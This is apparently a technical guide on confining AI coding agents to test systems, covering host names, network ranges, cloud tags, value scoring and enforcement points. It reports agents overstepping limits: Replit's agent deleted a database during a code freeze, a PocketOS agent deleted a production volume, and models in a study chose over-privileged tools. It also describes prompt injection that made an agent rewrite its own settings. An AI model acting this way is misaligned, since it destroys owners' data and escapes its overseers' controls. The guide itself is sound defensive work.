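If the company adds a test machine called `load1.example.com`, the allow list blocks agents from using it until someone renames it or adds it to the list. This error is easy to discover because the engineer who wanted the agent to use the machine will complain. With the deny list, nobody has a reason to complain about `orders-db`, and the company may discover the gap only after an agent has damaged the database. The allow list is therefore safer for protecting production. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's *coding agents* similarly recommends, for agents in general,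 starting with restrictive permissions and widening them as users learn how an agent behaves.

Sometimes an allow list is the only practical choice. The Paul Scherrer Institute's draft *Naming Conventions Infrastructure Servers* puts "test" in the names of test servers, such as `lx-puppet-test-01`, but adds no such label to the names of production servers. A deny list would therefore have to include every production server by name, while an allow list needs only a pattern that matches the test servers.

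Wikimedia's cloud machines have an even clearer boundary because they have their own domain and jump host. *Help:Accessing Cloud VPS instances* gives the pattern as `*.wikimedia.cloud`. A rule that let an agent connect only to that domain would exclude every host under `wmnet` and `wikimedia.org` without listing them. It would still be worth checking whether anyone depends on the cloud machines the agent could reach.

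An allow list fails when a machine with a test name starts doing production work. A team might build a small service on `web-03.test.example.com`, show it to a customer and never move it. The name still matches the allow list, but the machine is now a production system. The PSI draft shows how a server can change roles without changing its name. The alias `lx-repo` points to whichever server is in production, such as `lx-repo-01`, and staff can switch to another server by moving the alias. An allow list is safe only if the company gives a machine a production name before real users depend on it.

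### Better names and a single inventory

The most direct remedy is to enforce a naming rule. UC Irvine's *OIT Host Name Standard* requires names in the form service-environment-role, with a number at the end and a suggested maximum of 15 characters. The university's IT office set a June 2026 deadline for applying this form to all new hosts. Putting the environment in a fixed position makes patterns more precise. If a company used the same form and wrote "prod" for production, `*-prod-*` would match `shop-prod-db01` but not `product-docs`.

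However, naming rules rarely cover every machine. The UC Irvine standard applies only to new hosts, grants automatic exceptions to machines that arrive through one migration project, and lets a director approve other exceptions. Companies can reduce these gaps by having the software that creates machines reject names that break the rules, but they also need a record of existing machines whose names do.

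That record should be a single inventory that lists each machine's full name, short name, aliases and environment. A program can generate the access rules from it, so nobody has to guess whether `heron` is in production. The same program can check every entry against a proposed pattern and count the errors, as in the table above. Some organisations already do part of this. GitLab's *db-benchmarking bastion hosts* describes a command-line tool that manages the SSH configuration for those machines. The Tor Project keeps a database of machines with a field for each one's purpose. An inventory is only useful if it is complete, so a company should regularly compare it with the list of machines its cloud provider charges for.

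### Resolving names and refusing unknown ones

Once the names are in order, the rule should check the destination and refuse anything it can't identify. In OpenSSH, a configuration for an agent that may use only test machines could look like this:

```
CanonicalizeHostname always
CanonicalDomains test.example.com
CanonicalizeFallbackLocal no

Match final host "!*.test.example.com,!jump.example.com,*"
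    RefuseConnection "Agents may connect only to test machines."
```

The first two lines make the client complete short names using only the test domain, so `db1` always means the test database. The third makes the client stop with an error if it can't find a short name there. The `Match` line works as an allow list because `*` selects every destination and the exclamation marks exempt the test machines and the jump host. The word `final` delays the check until the client has completed the name. The full name `billing.example.com` and the address `10.20.0.11` match `*` but neither exception, so the client refuses them. The jump host must be exempt because the client uses the same file when it connects there, as PSI (2021) points out in its own SSH configuration.

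OpenSSH's developers added `RefuseConnection` in October 2025, in version 10.1. In June, Bern (2025) had asked them, in *Config to have "ssh too-old-host" error out*, for a way to display a message and skip the connection when he typed the name of an outdated server from habit. According to the newer manual, as distributed by Arch Linux, the client stops before it tries to connect, and the option can be used for reminders and warnings. It catches honest mistakes, but it is a setting on the engineer's own computer, so a company also needs a control on the network or the server.

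The client can also refuse machines by their host keys. Every SSH server has a host key, which the client uses to confirm that it has reached the right machine, and the client keeps a list of the keys it knows. With `StrictHostKeyChecking yes`, the client never adds keys to the list itself and won't connect to a machine that isn't on it. Wikimedia recommends this setting together with a script that generates the list, and the Tor Project tells its staff to copy a central list regularly so that their copy includes new hosts. A company could give its agents a list that contains only test machines, but it would also have to restrict the system-wide list on the same computer, because the client checks both.

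A list of host keys also depends on consistent names. Fedora Linux's *SSH Access Infrastructure SOP* tells maintainers to use a server's full name, because the client may otherwise report an unknown host key. If the client refuses unknown hosts, an agent that uses a short name may fail to reach a machine it is allowed to use. Completing the name before connecting, or including the short name in the generated list, solves this problem. Turning the check off would too, but it would also let the agent connect to machines that nobody has listed.

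Inefficient name lookups can slow the destination check. PSI's configuration translates each host name into an address to decide which jump host to use, and according to a note in the file, this makes connections "SUPER slow". Each of the configuration's 30 rules performs its own lookup, which probably explains most of the delay. A component that looked up the name once and compared the result with all the rules would avoid that delay. It should then connect to the address it checked, because a second lookup could return a different machine's address.

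## Identifying protected machines by network range, label and value

A computer translates a host name into a numerical IP address before connecting, and the network uses only the address to deliver the data. An administrator can write rules for addresses instead of names. In the fictional company's inventory, the pattern `*.prod.example.com` missed `billing`, `heron` and the bare address `10.20.0.11`. If the company gives every production machine an address that starts with `10.20`, one rule covers them all, whatever their names.

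A rule based on network addresses can't stop an agent from deleting a database through a cloud provider's API, because the request goes to the provider, not the database. Rules for such requests have to be based on the resource's label or on how much harm its loss would do.

### The arithmetic of a range

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number written as four numbers from 0 to 255, each standing for eight bits. CIDR (Classless Inter-Domain Routing) notation describes a block of addresses. In `10.20.0.0/16`, the `/16` means that all addresses in the block share their first 16 bits, so they start with `10.20`. The other 16 bits can have any value, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 addresses, from `10.20.0.0` to `10.20.255.255`. A block with the number *n* after the slash contains 2^(32−*n*) addresses, so a larger number means a smaller block.

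A firewall tests an address by comparing only the bits that all addresses in the block share. `10.20.5.7` is inside the block because it starts with `10.20`, while `10.21.0.9` is outside because its second number is different.

Suppose the company keeps its test machines in `10.20.99.0/24`, a block of 2^8 = 256 addresses inside the production range. Such a smaller block is called a subnet. Agents may use the test machines, so the rule for the whole range needs an exception. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, in which case the exception goes first:

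```
permit  10.20.99.0/24
deny    10.20.0.0/16
```

This blocks the other 65,280 addresses. In the opposite order, the firewall would block the test machines too. Where a ban always overrides an exception, as in Claude Code's permission rules, no order would work, so an administrator would have to replace the ban on the whole range with bans on eight smaller blocks, from `10.20.128.0/17`, with 32,768 addresses, down to `10.20.98.0/24`, with 256.

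A typing error in the exception can expose many machines. If the administrator writes `/20` instead of `/24`, the exception grows from 256 addresses to 4,096 and runs from `10.20.96.0` to `10.20.111.255`. A production database at `10.20.100.8` would then be open to agents. The mistake is hard to spot because the boundary falls in the middle of the third number. Putting the test machines in a separate range, such as `10.30.0.0/16`, is better because the production rule then needs no exception.

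Network ranges work only if addresses were assigned by environment. In an older network, where machines got the next free address as they arrived, production and test machines may be so mixed that no range separates them. The company then has to list individual addresses or renumber its machines. It also has to check for servers with both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address, because each address needs its own rule.

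### Turning a range into a boundary

An address range only describes a set of machines. To protect them, a company has to check the addresses on traffic before it reaches them. Segmentation means dividing a network into parts with controlled connections between them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a guide from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, says organisations traditionally segmented networks with address ranges, virtual local networks and devices that accept or reject connections by fixed rules. Separating development from production is a standard example.

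Suppose the company puts a firewall in front of its production network and sets up a jump host at `10.10.0.5`, outside the production range. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine, and SSH normally uses port 22. The firewall applies these rules from top to bottom.

| Source | Destination | Port | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `10.10.0.5` (the jump host) | `10.20.0.0/16` | 22 | Permit |
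| Any company laptop | `10.20.99.0/24` | Any | Permit |
| Anywhere | `10.20.0.0/16` | Any | Refuse |

A real list would also let customers reach the web servers. With these rules, an agent on a laptop can't connect directly to the production database, even if it has a valid key. It has to go through the jump host, where the company can require a separate login and refuse the accounts that agents use. But if the jump host accepts the engineer's key from an agent, the firewall will let the agent's connection through to the database, because it comes from the jump host's permitted address.

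A new boundary can also cut a production server off from a machine it depends on, such as an old office file server that nobody remembered. CISA recommends identifying these dependencies first and suggests running new rules in a mode that only reports violations. The company can then correct the rules before they block anything.

The firewall controls only traffic that passes through it. If the company runs an agent on a build server inside `10.20.0.0/16`, the agent may be able to reach databases in the same range without passing through the firewall. Smaller segments reduce this problem. CISA's guide contrasts a data centre where all servers share one segment with one where each server can communicate only with the servers it needs. It calls the second design microsegmentation.

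Companies can also run a firewall on each server. This protects the server wherever it is, but someone has to install and maintain the software on every machine, and some older equipment can't run it. Network firewalls avoid that work but usually have less information about who is making a request. If a company only wants to keep agents off production, the simplest arrangement is often to run the agents outside the production network and put one firewall in between.

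### Limits on outgoing traffic

The company can also restrict connections from the agent's end. If the agent runs in a sandbox or on its own virtual machine, a filter there can block outgoing traffic to `10.20.0.0/16`. An allow list is safer. It might permit only the model provider, the company's code repository, a package registry (a site that distributes software components) and the test subnet. Outside services often change their addresses, so the filter usually identifies them by domain name.

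A firewall around production protects it from every laptop and server outside, including ones the company has forgotten. A filter around the agent's environment covers every destination, including other companies' systems, and makes it harder for the agent to send data to an unknown party. The filter applies only while the agent runs in that environment, so production still needs the firewall in case an engineer starts the same agent program directly on a laptop.

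An agent on a cloud machine may also be able to reach the metadata endpoint, a local address where programs can get the machine's cloud credentials. This address is outside the production range, `10.20.0.0/16`, so a rule for that range doesn't cover it. The company should block the endpoint for the agent or give the machine's role no rights over production.

Claude Code's auto mode has a setting where administrators can describe these limits. According to Anthropic, the model that reviews commands assumes by default that the agent is on an ordinary machine with open internet access. Administrators can specify which hosts the network permits, whether the agent should reach the metadata endpoint, and which cloud identity the task uses. The model blocks requests for the machine's own credentials until an administrator names that identity. The entries are plain sentences that the model interprets,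 so an administrator who describes an outgoing allow list must still set it up separately.

### Addresses that change hands or stand for many machines

A rule for an IP address can remain in place after the machine it was written for is gone. In *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale*, Pauley, Domico and colleagues (2025) explain that cloud servers get a private address for internal traffic and, if they accept connections from the internet, a public one from a pool that all customers share. When a customer gives up a public address, the provider can assign it to someone else. AWS picks addresses more or less at random and waits 30 minutes before reusing one.

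If the company lets its agents connect to a test server at a public address, then deletes the server but forgets to remove the rule, another cloud customer could soon have that address, and an agent with old instructions might send test data or a password there. *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) studied such outdated settings by starting more than 3 million servers in one AWS region over 101 days in 2021. The servers were assigned 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the available pool, and received over 5 million cloud messages, many with sensitive data such as financial transactions or locations. The researchers also found 5,446 domains that an attacker could have exploited through outdated settings.

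These figures are five years old, and Amazon was planning countermeasures when the paper came out, so the rates may be lower now. The figures still show that customers often forget to delete old references.

Leftover rules can also admit outsiders: if the production firewall still permits the public address of a server the company no longer uses, the next customer assigned that address passes the check. Pauley and colleagues consider this very hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to get the right address by chance and then work out which systems it can reach, and they knew of no real case. Even so, the company should remove the rule in the same step that releases the address, and should never accept an address in place of a key.

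Private addresses can also change quickly. Many companies run their programs in containers, isolated packages that start and stop as demand changes. *Fleet-Scale Pod Deployment with VPC-Native Networking in Managed Kubernetes* (2026) describes an AWS arrangement in which each machine keeps a small stock of addresses for its containers. When the stock runs out, the machine can get a `/28` block of 16 more. If test and production containers run on the same machine, both can draw on the same block, and an address may pass from a test container to a production one within hours. Running them on separate machines in separate subnets makes it possible to tell them apart by network range again.

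Several machines can also share one address. An office gateway usually gives all outgoing connections the same public address, so a cloud service can't use it to tell an agent's laptop from other laptops in the office. Similarly, one gateway can receive requests for both the test and live versions of a website. An address rule can then only permit or block both, so the gateway has to tell them apart, for example by the site name in the request.

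### Deleting a database without connecting to it

The most serious gap is the cloud provider's control plane. Suppose the production database is at `10.20.0.11` and the firewall blocks all traffic to it from laptops. An agent rebuilding the database can use the cloud command line, which sends a deletion request over the public internet to an address owned by the provider. The provider checks the credential and deletes the database. The agent never connects to `10.20.0.11`, so the firewall has nothing to block. The PocketOS agent deleted a production volume this way.

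Blocking the provider's API would prevent this, but the agent may need the same API to manage test machines. The connection is encrypted, so an ordinary firewall can't distinguish a request to list test servers from one to delete a production database. The provider has to make that distinction, since it receives the whole request.

According to AWS, a request names an action, a resource, the user or role making the request, and the account they belong to. AWS checks the credential, then the policies that apply, and carries out the request only if those policies allow every part of it. A company can therefore write a policy against deleting a particular database, and the policy will apply whether the request comes from the office, a sandbox or a hotel.

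A simpler approach is to keep test and production in separate cloud accounts and give the agent a credential for the test account only. The agent then has no rights in the production account unless someone grants them. Companies that have mixed the two in one account need a way to tell the resources apart, and most cloud providers offer labels for this.

### The zero trust objection

Some security specialists object to relying on network location at all. Under an approach called zero trust, a system checks each request on its merits, wherever it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), states that "Network location alone does not imply trust." A request from inside the company's network should meet the same security requirements as one from outside.

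Their analogy is an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the security checkpoint and the staff treat them all as trusted. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people already past it. A company network often works the same way, so an attacker who gets in can move from one machine to the next. The objection is especially relevant to an agent on an engineer's laptop, because the agent starts inside the network. In addition, some of the company's resources are in the cloud, outside its own network.

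This is a good argument against using an address to grant access, but a much weaker one against using it to refuse access. The firewall in the example blocks laptops from production, but a connection that gets through still needs a valid key. Rose and colleagues themselves list microsegmentation as one of three ways to build a zero trust system, and they want the area behind each checkpoint to be as small as possible. The US National Security Agency's zero trust guidance also includes segmentation as a way to limit movement through a network.

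Segmentation also limits damage when the other checks fail. If an agent gets a credential that works on every server, a firewall that confines it to a `/28` block lets it reach at most 16 addresses, compared with 65,536 in the production range. CISA says small segments help contain bugs and misconfigured systems as well as malware, so they should also help contain an agent that does more than it was asked to do.

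Small segments take more work, however. Rose and colleagues call simple firewalls a very poor choice for microsegmentation because they are costly to administer and hard to adapt. They also warn that a gateway in front of a group of resources may not protect each one individually. An agent allowed to reach one database in the group might be able to find the others. The company should therefore keep the boundary and also have each database check who is asking.

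### Labels and who may change them

A label, which AWS calls a tag, is a name and a value, such as `environment=production`, that a customer attaches to a resource. Unlike an address, it can stay the same when the customer moves the machine to another network. The provider can check the label on every API request, so a rule based on labels can cover control plane requests that a rule based on network ranges would miss.

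AWS's *Control access to EC2 resources using resource tags* outlines a policy that lets users delete virtual machines except those with the label `environment=production`. The version below also protects the label:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
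        "ec2:TerminateInstances",
        "ec2:CreateTags",
        "ec2:DeleteTags"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "aws:ResourceTag/environment": "production"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement allows the agent's role to delete ("terminate") any virtual machine. The second forbids this for production machines, and in AWS a ban overrides any permission. It also forbids adding, changing or removing labels on those machines. Otherwise, if another policy allowed the role to edit labels, the agent could remove a machine's protective label, perhaps while tidying up, and then delete the machine. AWS's *Using tags to control access to Elastic Beanstalk resources* includes the same precaution in a policy for web applications. NCC Group, a security consultancy, also advises against letting users change a label that determines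 their own access.

Agents may still have good reasons to edit other labels, for example to mark a machine for deletion at the end of the week. The company can list the labels an agent may change. AWS's *Control access to tags* gives an example in which a role may remove only the label `temporary`. Deployment pipelines often use their own credentials to set labels from a configuration file, so if an agent can edit that file, somebody should review changes to the labels in it.

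The policy above, like any deny list, protects only the machines it matches. If nobody has labelled a production database server, the condition doesn't match and the agent may delete it. The same happens if someone wrote `prod` or `Production` instead of `production`, because the value must match exactly. A safer policy allows an action only on machines with a test label. AWS gives an example that lets users start, stop and delete machines in the test environment. Under such a policy, AWS refuses a request to delete an unlabelled machine unless another policy allows it. The agent must not be able to add the test label itself, so its role should not have permission to set the `environment` label on any machine.

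AWS warns that some services let one machine have both `stack=production` and `Stack=test`, even though policies treat `stack` and `Stack` as the same label name. It recommends limiting which label names people can use.

Companies can require labels on new virtual machines. An example policy from AWS requires an `env` label with the value `sandbox`, `dev` or `prod`. AWS says a separate tag policy can prevent people from later changing a label to a value that isn't on the approved list. But these rules check only that a value is permitted, so a `dev` label, like a test name, stays valid after a server starts doing production work.

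A label also applies only to the resource that has it. In AWS, a disk is a separate resource from the virtual machine that uses it, so the machine's label doesn't protect the disk. Disks, databases and backups each need their own label, and a policy against deleting production machines has to be matched by policies that cover them. Some services don't support labels in access policies, so a separate account is the better protection for those.

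### Meta's scores for actions and assets

A label such as `environment=production` applies equally to all production systems, although losing a table of payments is much worse than losing a cache that the system can rebuild in a minute. Companies can instead select resources by value, meaning how much harm their loss or misuse would cause. Meta (2026) described such a scheme in June. The company uses language models to score its thousands of services and millions of data stores because there are far too many for a small team to classify by hand.

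The scheme bases each decision on three things:

- **Identity:** whether the request comes from a person, an agent or another automated system. Meta gives agents signed credentials so that its systems can recognise them.
- **Action:** what the request would do, with a risk score.
- **Asset:** the data or service that the request would affect, with a score for its importance.

To score actions, a model reads the definitions of Meta's internal interfaces and sorts each operation into a category, such as reading or deleting data. Meta has built similar classifiers for command-line tools and code review. To score assets, other classifiers have to identify the class of data, such as user, employee or operational data, and then each item's importance within that class. Operational data, for example, includes both critical access lists and records of little importance.

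Meta then uses the scores to write rules. Some rules forbid an agent from taking certain actions on any asset, such as creating new identities or raising its own privileges. Other rules depend on the asset, so an agent might be allowed to do anything in a short-lived test database but not to change a production database that holds security settings. A sandbox adds general limits, for example on tools that run one command on millions of servers.

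Meta illustrates the scheme with two requests that use the same operation:

```
deleteTable(db=employee.db, table=employee_hr_data)
deleteTable(db=test.db, table=synthetic_test_data)
```

Both requests involve the same identity and the same action, which is dangerous because it destroys data. The first table contains staff records, so the request is high-risk and Meta's rules would block it. The second contains invented test data that anyone can generate again, so the agent may delete it. A rule based only on the action would have to block both requests or permit both. A rule based on host names or addresses would have the same problem if the two databases were on the same server.

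Meta's article doesn't give scores for these tables or a formula for combining them. Suppose, for example, that both scores run from 0 to 10 and that the system refuses an agent's request if their product is above 40. All the numbers in this table are invented, as are the last two requests.

| Agent's request | Action risk | Asset importance | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `employee_hr_data` | 9 | 9 | 81 | Refuse |
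| Delete `synthetic_test_data` | 9 | 1 | 9 | Permit |
| Read `employee_hr_data` | 2 | 9 | 18 | Permit |
| Delete `tmp_export_4`, which contains the only copy of last year's payroll | 9 | 4 | 36 | Permit |

The last two decisions are probably wrong. Reading staff records destroys nothing, but it could expose salaries and home addresses, so a company would need a separate score for confidentiality or a rule about who may read the table. The payroll table received a low score because its name suggests a temporary file. Scoring a table mainly by its name can lead to the same errors as using a host pattern. The model also needs other evidence, such as the table's columns, the programs that use it and whether a backup exists.

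Meta gives no error rates for its classifiers, so outsiders can't tell how often the classifiers misjudge an important asset. Scoring assets in advance lets people check the scores before an agent makes a request. They can start with the assets that have low scores and many users, where a mistake would do the most harm. A model that judges each command as it arrives leaves less time for such checks.

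Scores also go out of date. Meta says that new services and data appear every day and that some owners are making their interfaces safer for agents. It is working on classifiers that run continuously, so a score could rise or fall as a system changes. An asset without a score should count as important until it has one. Otherwise a new database would be least protected in its first days, when it may not have a backup yet.

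The scheme also depends on recognising the agent. If an agent passes its request through another system, or mistakenly runs with an engineer's credential, Meta's rules for agents may not apply. Meta acknowledges this risk. It also tests its rules and measures how often they interrupt legitimate work.

Smaller companies can describe valuable systems in words instead of scoring them. Claude Code's auto mode treats any host with `prod` or `production` in its name as sensitive by default. According to Anthropic, administrators can instead list the hosts that count as production, the places that hold sensitive data, and the infrastructure that an agent may change only if the user has named the change. A list of sensitive hosts replaces the default name-based rule, so it should come from the full inventory. A company that lists only its two main databases may lose the protection for its other production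 hosts.

### Comparing the four methods

A company with ten servers can decide the value of each one in an afternoon and may not need a model. It will still benefit from using several methods, because one may catch a machine that another misses. For example, a forgotten server is likely to lack a production name and a label, but it may still have an address in the production range.

| Method | Upkeep | Typical error | Unknown machine |
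|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Enforce a naming rule and list the exceptions | A production machine has an unusual name | A deny list misses it unless its name happens to match; an allow list blocks it unless it has a test name |
| Range | Assign addresses by environment and delete old rules | An exception is too wide, or the request goes through the control plane | A deny rule blocks direct connections if the machine is in the production range; an allow list blocks them unless it is in a permitted range |
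| Label | Label every resource and restrict who may change labels | A label is missing, misspelt or out of date | A deny rule misses it if it has no label; a rule that allows only test labels protects it |
| Value | Score new assets and review old scores | An important asset has a low score | The default score decides, so it should be high |

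## Where a rule is enforced and how it is tested

If the fictional company decides that no agent may connect to production, that rule has no effect until something applies it. An enforcement point is the component that stops a request or lets it through, such as the agent program, the sandbox, a jump host or the server. The table also includes instructions to the model because they are the easiest place to write the rule.

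| Place | Form the rule might take | What it can check | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Do not connect to production" | Nothing; the model reads the text and decides | Anyone who can edit the instruction file, often including the agent |
| Agent program | A ban on `ssh` commands that name a production host | The tool and the text of the command | The user, unless an administrator manages the settings |
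| Sandbox | A list of permitted network destinations | Files and destinations, however the command is written | The user or an administrator |
| Jump host | A ban on the agents' accounts | The account, its source address and the destination | The jump host's administrators |
| Server | A ban on the agents' accounts | The account, its key and its source address | Anyone with root access to the server |

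### Instructions to the model

An instruction works with any agent program and covers every route into production, because the model reads it before choosing between SSH, a database client and the cloud command line. But it protects production only if the model follows it. According to Anthropic, instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database during a code freeze that existed only as instructions.

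One failure doesn't show how often models ignore instructions, but even a low rate makes a breach likely over enough tasks. If an agent had a 1% chance of breaking the rule in each task, and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 tasks would be 63%.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured a related tendency to choose a more powerful tool than the task needs in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They generated 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, infrastructure and healthcare. Each scenario gave the model being tested a request and six tools, three with ordinary rights and three with broader ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every ordinary tool could do the job alone, so the model being tested never needed a broader one.

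In one scenario, the user asked for a higher request limit on a service in staging. Qwen3-4B, a small model, immediately used an administrator override, although three ordinary staging tools could have made the change.

The simulation also tested how models react to setbacks. The first call to an ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool worked. The broader tools worked on the first call. Each model had five turns, and the researchers counted a scenario against it if it used a broader tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

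The table shows how often each of the 11 models did so. The paper's text gives exact overall rates only for the two worst models, so the table's other overall rates are calculated from the paper's breakdown by type of risk.

| Model | All scenarios | Infrastructure scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 19.6% |
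| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 53.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 64.3% |

Nine of the 11 models did worse on infrastructure tasks than overall. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. An agent that behaves well in a demonstration may therefore behave differently during an outage, when many things fail at once.

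The researchers then gave three small Qwen models a security instruction to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and, after an error, to retry or try another tool at the same permission level before moving to a higher one. The instruction lowered the rate, but its effect weakened once ordinary tools had failed.

Training the models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce their use of unnecessarily powerful tools either. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In a second model, that rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense because the users in these scenarios asked for ordinary things, and the risk came from how the model chose to do them.

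Training aimed at privilege worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on 1,994 examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model earned a score of 1 for finishing with ordinary tools and lost a point for using a broader tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. But the training used the same kind of simulated errors as the test, so the improvement might be smaller on real systems. Even 27% is far too high for a production database.

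The study supports the claim that instructions aren't a boundary, because a clear instruction to prefer smaller tools made the models choose administrator tools less often but didn't stop them. It didn't use real systems or test a flat ban such as "do not connect to production", which may be easier to follow. The models could choose an administrator tool only because it was on their list, so a simpler remedy is for a company to remove it rather than rely on the model's preference.

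Instructions are still worth writing. An agent told to use `db1.test.example.com` is less likely to waste time on attempts that another control will block. Instructions can also express rules that are hard to turn into a pattern, such as leaving billing alone on the last day of the month. They work best when they offer an alternative. In Codex, an administrator who forbids a command can attach a reason, and an example in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* names a safer command to use instead.

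### Permission settings in the agent program

The agent program can refuse a command before it runs. In Claude Code, this setting forbids SSH commands that name a production host:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(ssh *.prod.example.com*)"]
  }
}
```

Claude Code applies the rule itself, so enforcement does not depend on the model following it. The program checks each part of a command and ignores certain common prefixes, such as one that sets a time limit. A rule can also ban a whole tool. Claude Code then removes the tool from the list the model receives, which is the remedy the privilege study suggests.

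The rule above still depends on the command's text, so it misses SSH aliases, as any host pattern does, and other programs that can open a connection. According to Anthropic, a rule of this kind covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Banning `ssh` altogether would also stop agents from using it for test machines, because an allow rule can't make an exception to a ban.

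The company can get more control by writing a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before each tool call. For an SSH command, the hook could find out which destination the SSH client would actually use and check it against the inventory. A hook can block a command that the ordinary rules allow, but its approval doesn't override a ban.

None of this affects a different agent program on the same laptop. The company has to write the rule again for Codex, where an administrator can mark commands that start with `ssh` as "forbidden" or require the user's approval before they run. Codex combines these rules with the user's own and applies the strictest.

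### Settings that only administrators can change

If engineers can edit the deny rule, one of them will probably remove it on a busy day. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a layer that users' own settings can't override, except in some cases where a user's stricter value still applies. Administrators can also use this layer to disable the mode that skips permission prompts, or to make Claude Code ignore all permission rules from other sources. In Codex, the equivalent layer is called "requirements". Codex also has "managed defaults", but users can change these during a session, so a ban placed there isn't binding.

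Administrators can install these policies on each computer or have the agent program download them. Downloading is convenient, but it can fail.

| Situation | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Several sources deliver a policy | By default, it uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most settings from the others | It combines them and uses the higher-ranked source where they conflict |
| The download fails and the computer has no valid stored copy | By default, it starts without the downloaded policy | It starts without the downloaded policy |
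| How to close the gap | Install the policy on the computer, or set the program to exit if the download fails | Install the requirements on the computer |

Claude Code by default takes its policy from only one source, so a company can disable its production ban by accident. Suppose the ban is in a file on every laptop, and an administrator later sets a default model for everyone in the web console. Claude Code then takes its policy from the console and ignores the ban in the file. It shows no warning, although its `/status` command lists the source it skipped. The company can avoid this by keeping the whole policy in one place or by telling Claude Code to merge its sources. Merging is safe only if administrators control all of the sources.

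Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* also describes a short gap in enforcement at startup. On a computer with no stored policy, a session can open while the policy is still downloading, and the restrictions take effect only when the download finishes. The document recommends settings installed on the device for stronger protection, because the operating system can stop users from modifying the file. Those settings don't apply to sessions in Anthropic's cloud, however, so a company that runs sessions in both places needs both kinds of settings.

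### The sandbox

A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, however the model wrote it. If the sandbox permits connections only to test machines and a few outside services, the operating system blocks any other connection, whether it comes from a plain `ssh` command, an alias, a script or an unfamiliar program. The sandbox can also hide files. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, recommends blocking agents' access to SSH keys, credential stores and cloud settings. If a network rule mistakenly allows a connection to production, an agent still can't log in with a key it is unable to read.

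OpenAI says its agent program, Codex, runs with network access off by default. A company that turns access on can limit it to a list of permitted domains. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that an exact name on this list matches only itself, so an entry for `test.example.com` doesn't admit `db1.test.example.com`. OpenAI applies similar limits to its own staff. According to *Running Codex safely*, the company requires the sandbox, permits expected destinations and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

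In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and any programs they start, but not other tools. A request through an MCP tool server can still reach a production database unless the server has its own limits or the company forbids the tool.

An agent may also reach production indirectly through a permitted destination. Most agents need access to the company's code repository, where merging a change can trigger the deployment pipeline. The sandbox can't distinguish a harmless code change from one that reconfigures the database, so the pipeline needs separate protection, for example a required review before a merge.

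With its sandbox on, Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without asking, even if a rule requires it to ask before every shell command. A company that relies on both the sandbox and approval prompts should write ask rules for specific commands, because those still produce a prompt.

### The jump host and the server

If the firewall forces connections through a jump host, a rule on that host applies to every agent program on every computer. Engineers and agents can't change the rule unless they have administrator rights on the host.

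If the jump host leads only to production, it can refuse the agents' accounts completely. If agents also use it to reach test machines, OpenSSH's server software has a setting called `PermitOpen` that lists the destinations to which an account may forward a connection:

```
Match Group agents
    PermitOpen db1.test.example.com:22 web-03.test.example.com:22
```

The `PermitOpen` list has to contain exact names, so someone must update it when the company adds a test machine. The agents' accounts should have no shell on the jump host, because a program started there could open new connections that `PermitOpen` doesn't restrict. The connection through the jump host is normally encrypted from end to end, so the jump host can check where it goes but not which commands it carries.

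The production server is the last place to stop an SSH connection. OpenSSH lets its administrator list the users or groups who may log in and those who may not. A ban overrides a permission, and once a list of permitted groups exists, nobody outside those groups can log in:

```
AllowGroups production-engineers
```

This line makes the server refuse an agent's account even if the agent has a valid key and every earlier control has failed. An allow list is again safer than a ban on the group `agents`, because somebody might create an agent account and forget to add it to that group. A server can also limit an account to one fixed command, which is useful when an agent needs only a little access.

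Both rules work only if agents have their own accounts instead of using an engineer's key. Like any control on SSH, they don't cover direct database connections or requests to the cloud provider.

Server rules often fail through neglect. The company might build a new server from an old template that lacks the `AllowGroups` line, or change the line on 40 servers and miss one. A new rule also doesn't end sessions that are already open. The company should put the rule in the template, check every server against it regularly and close open sessions after an urgent change.

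### Agents must not edit their own rules

None of these controls is reliable if the agent can rewrite it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could modify its own settings file. An attacker's hidden text could get it to add commands to the list that ran automatically. They recommend preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any edit. This also prevents over-eager changes, since an agent trying to finish a task may treat a blocked command as a configuration problem to fix.

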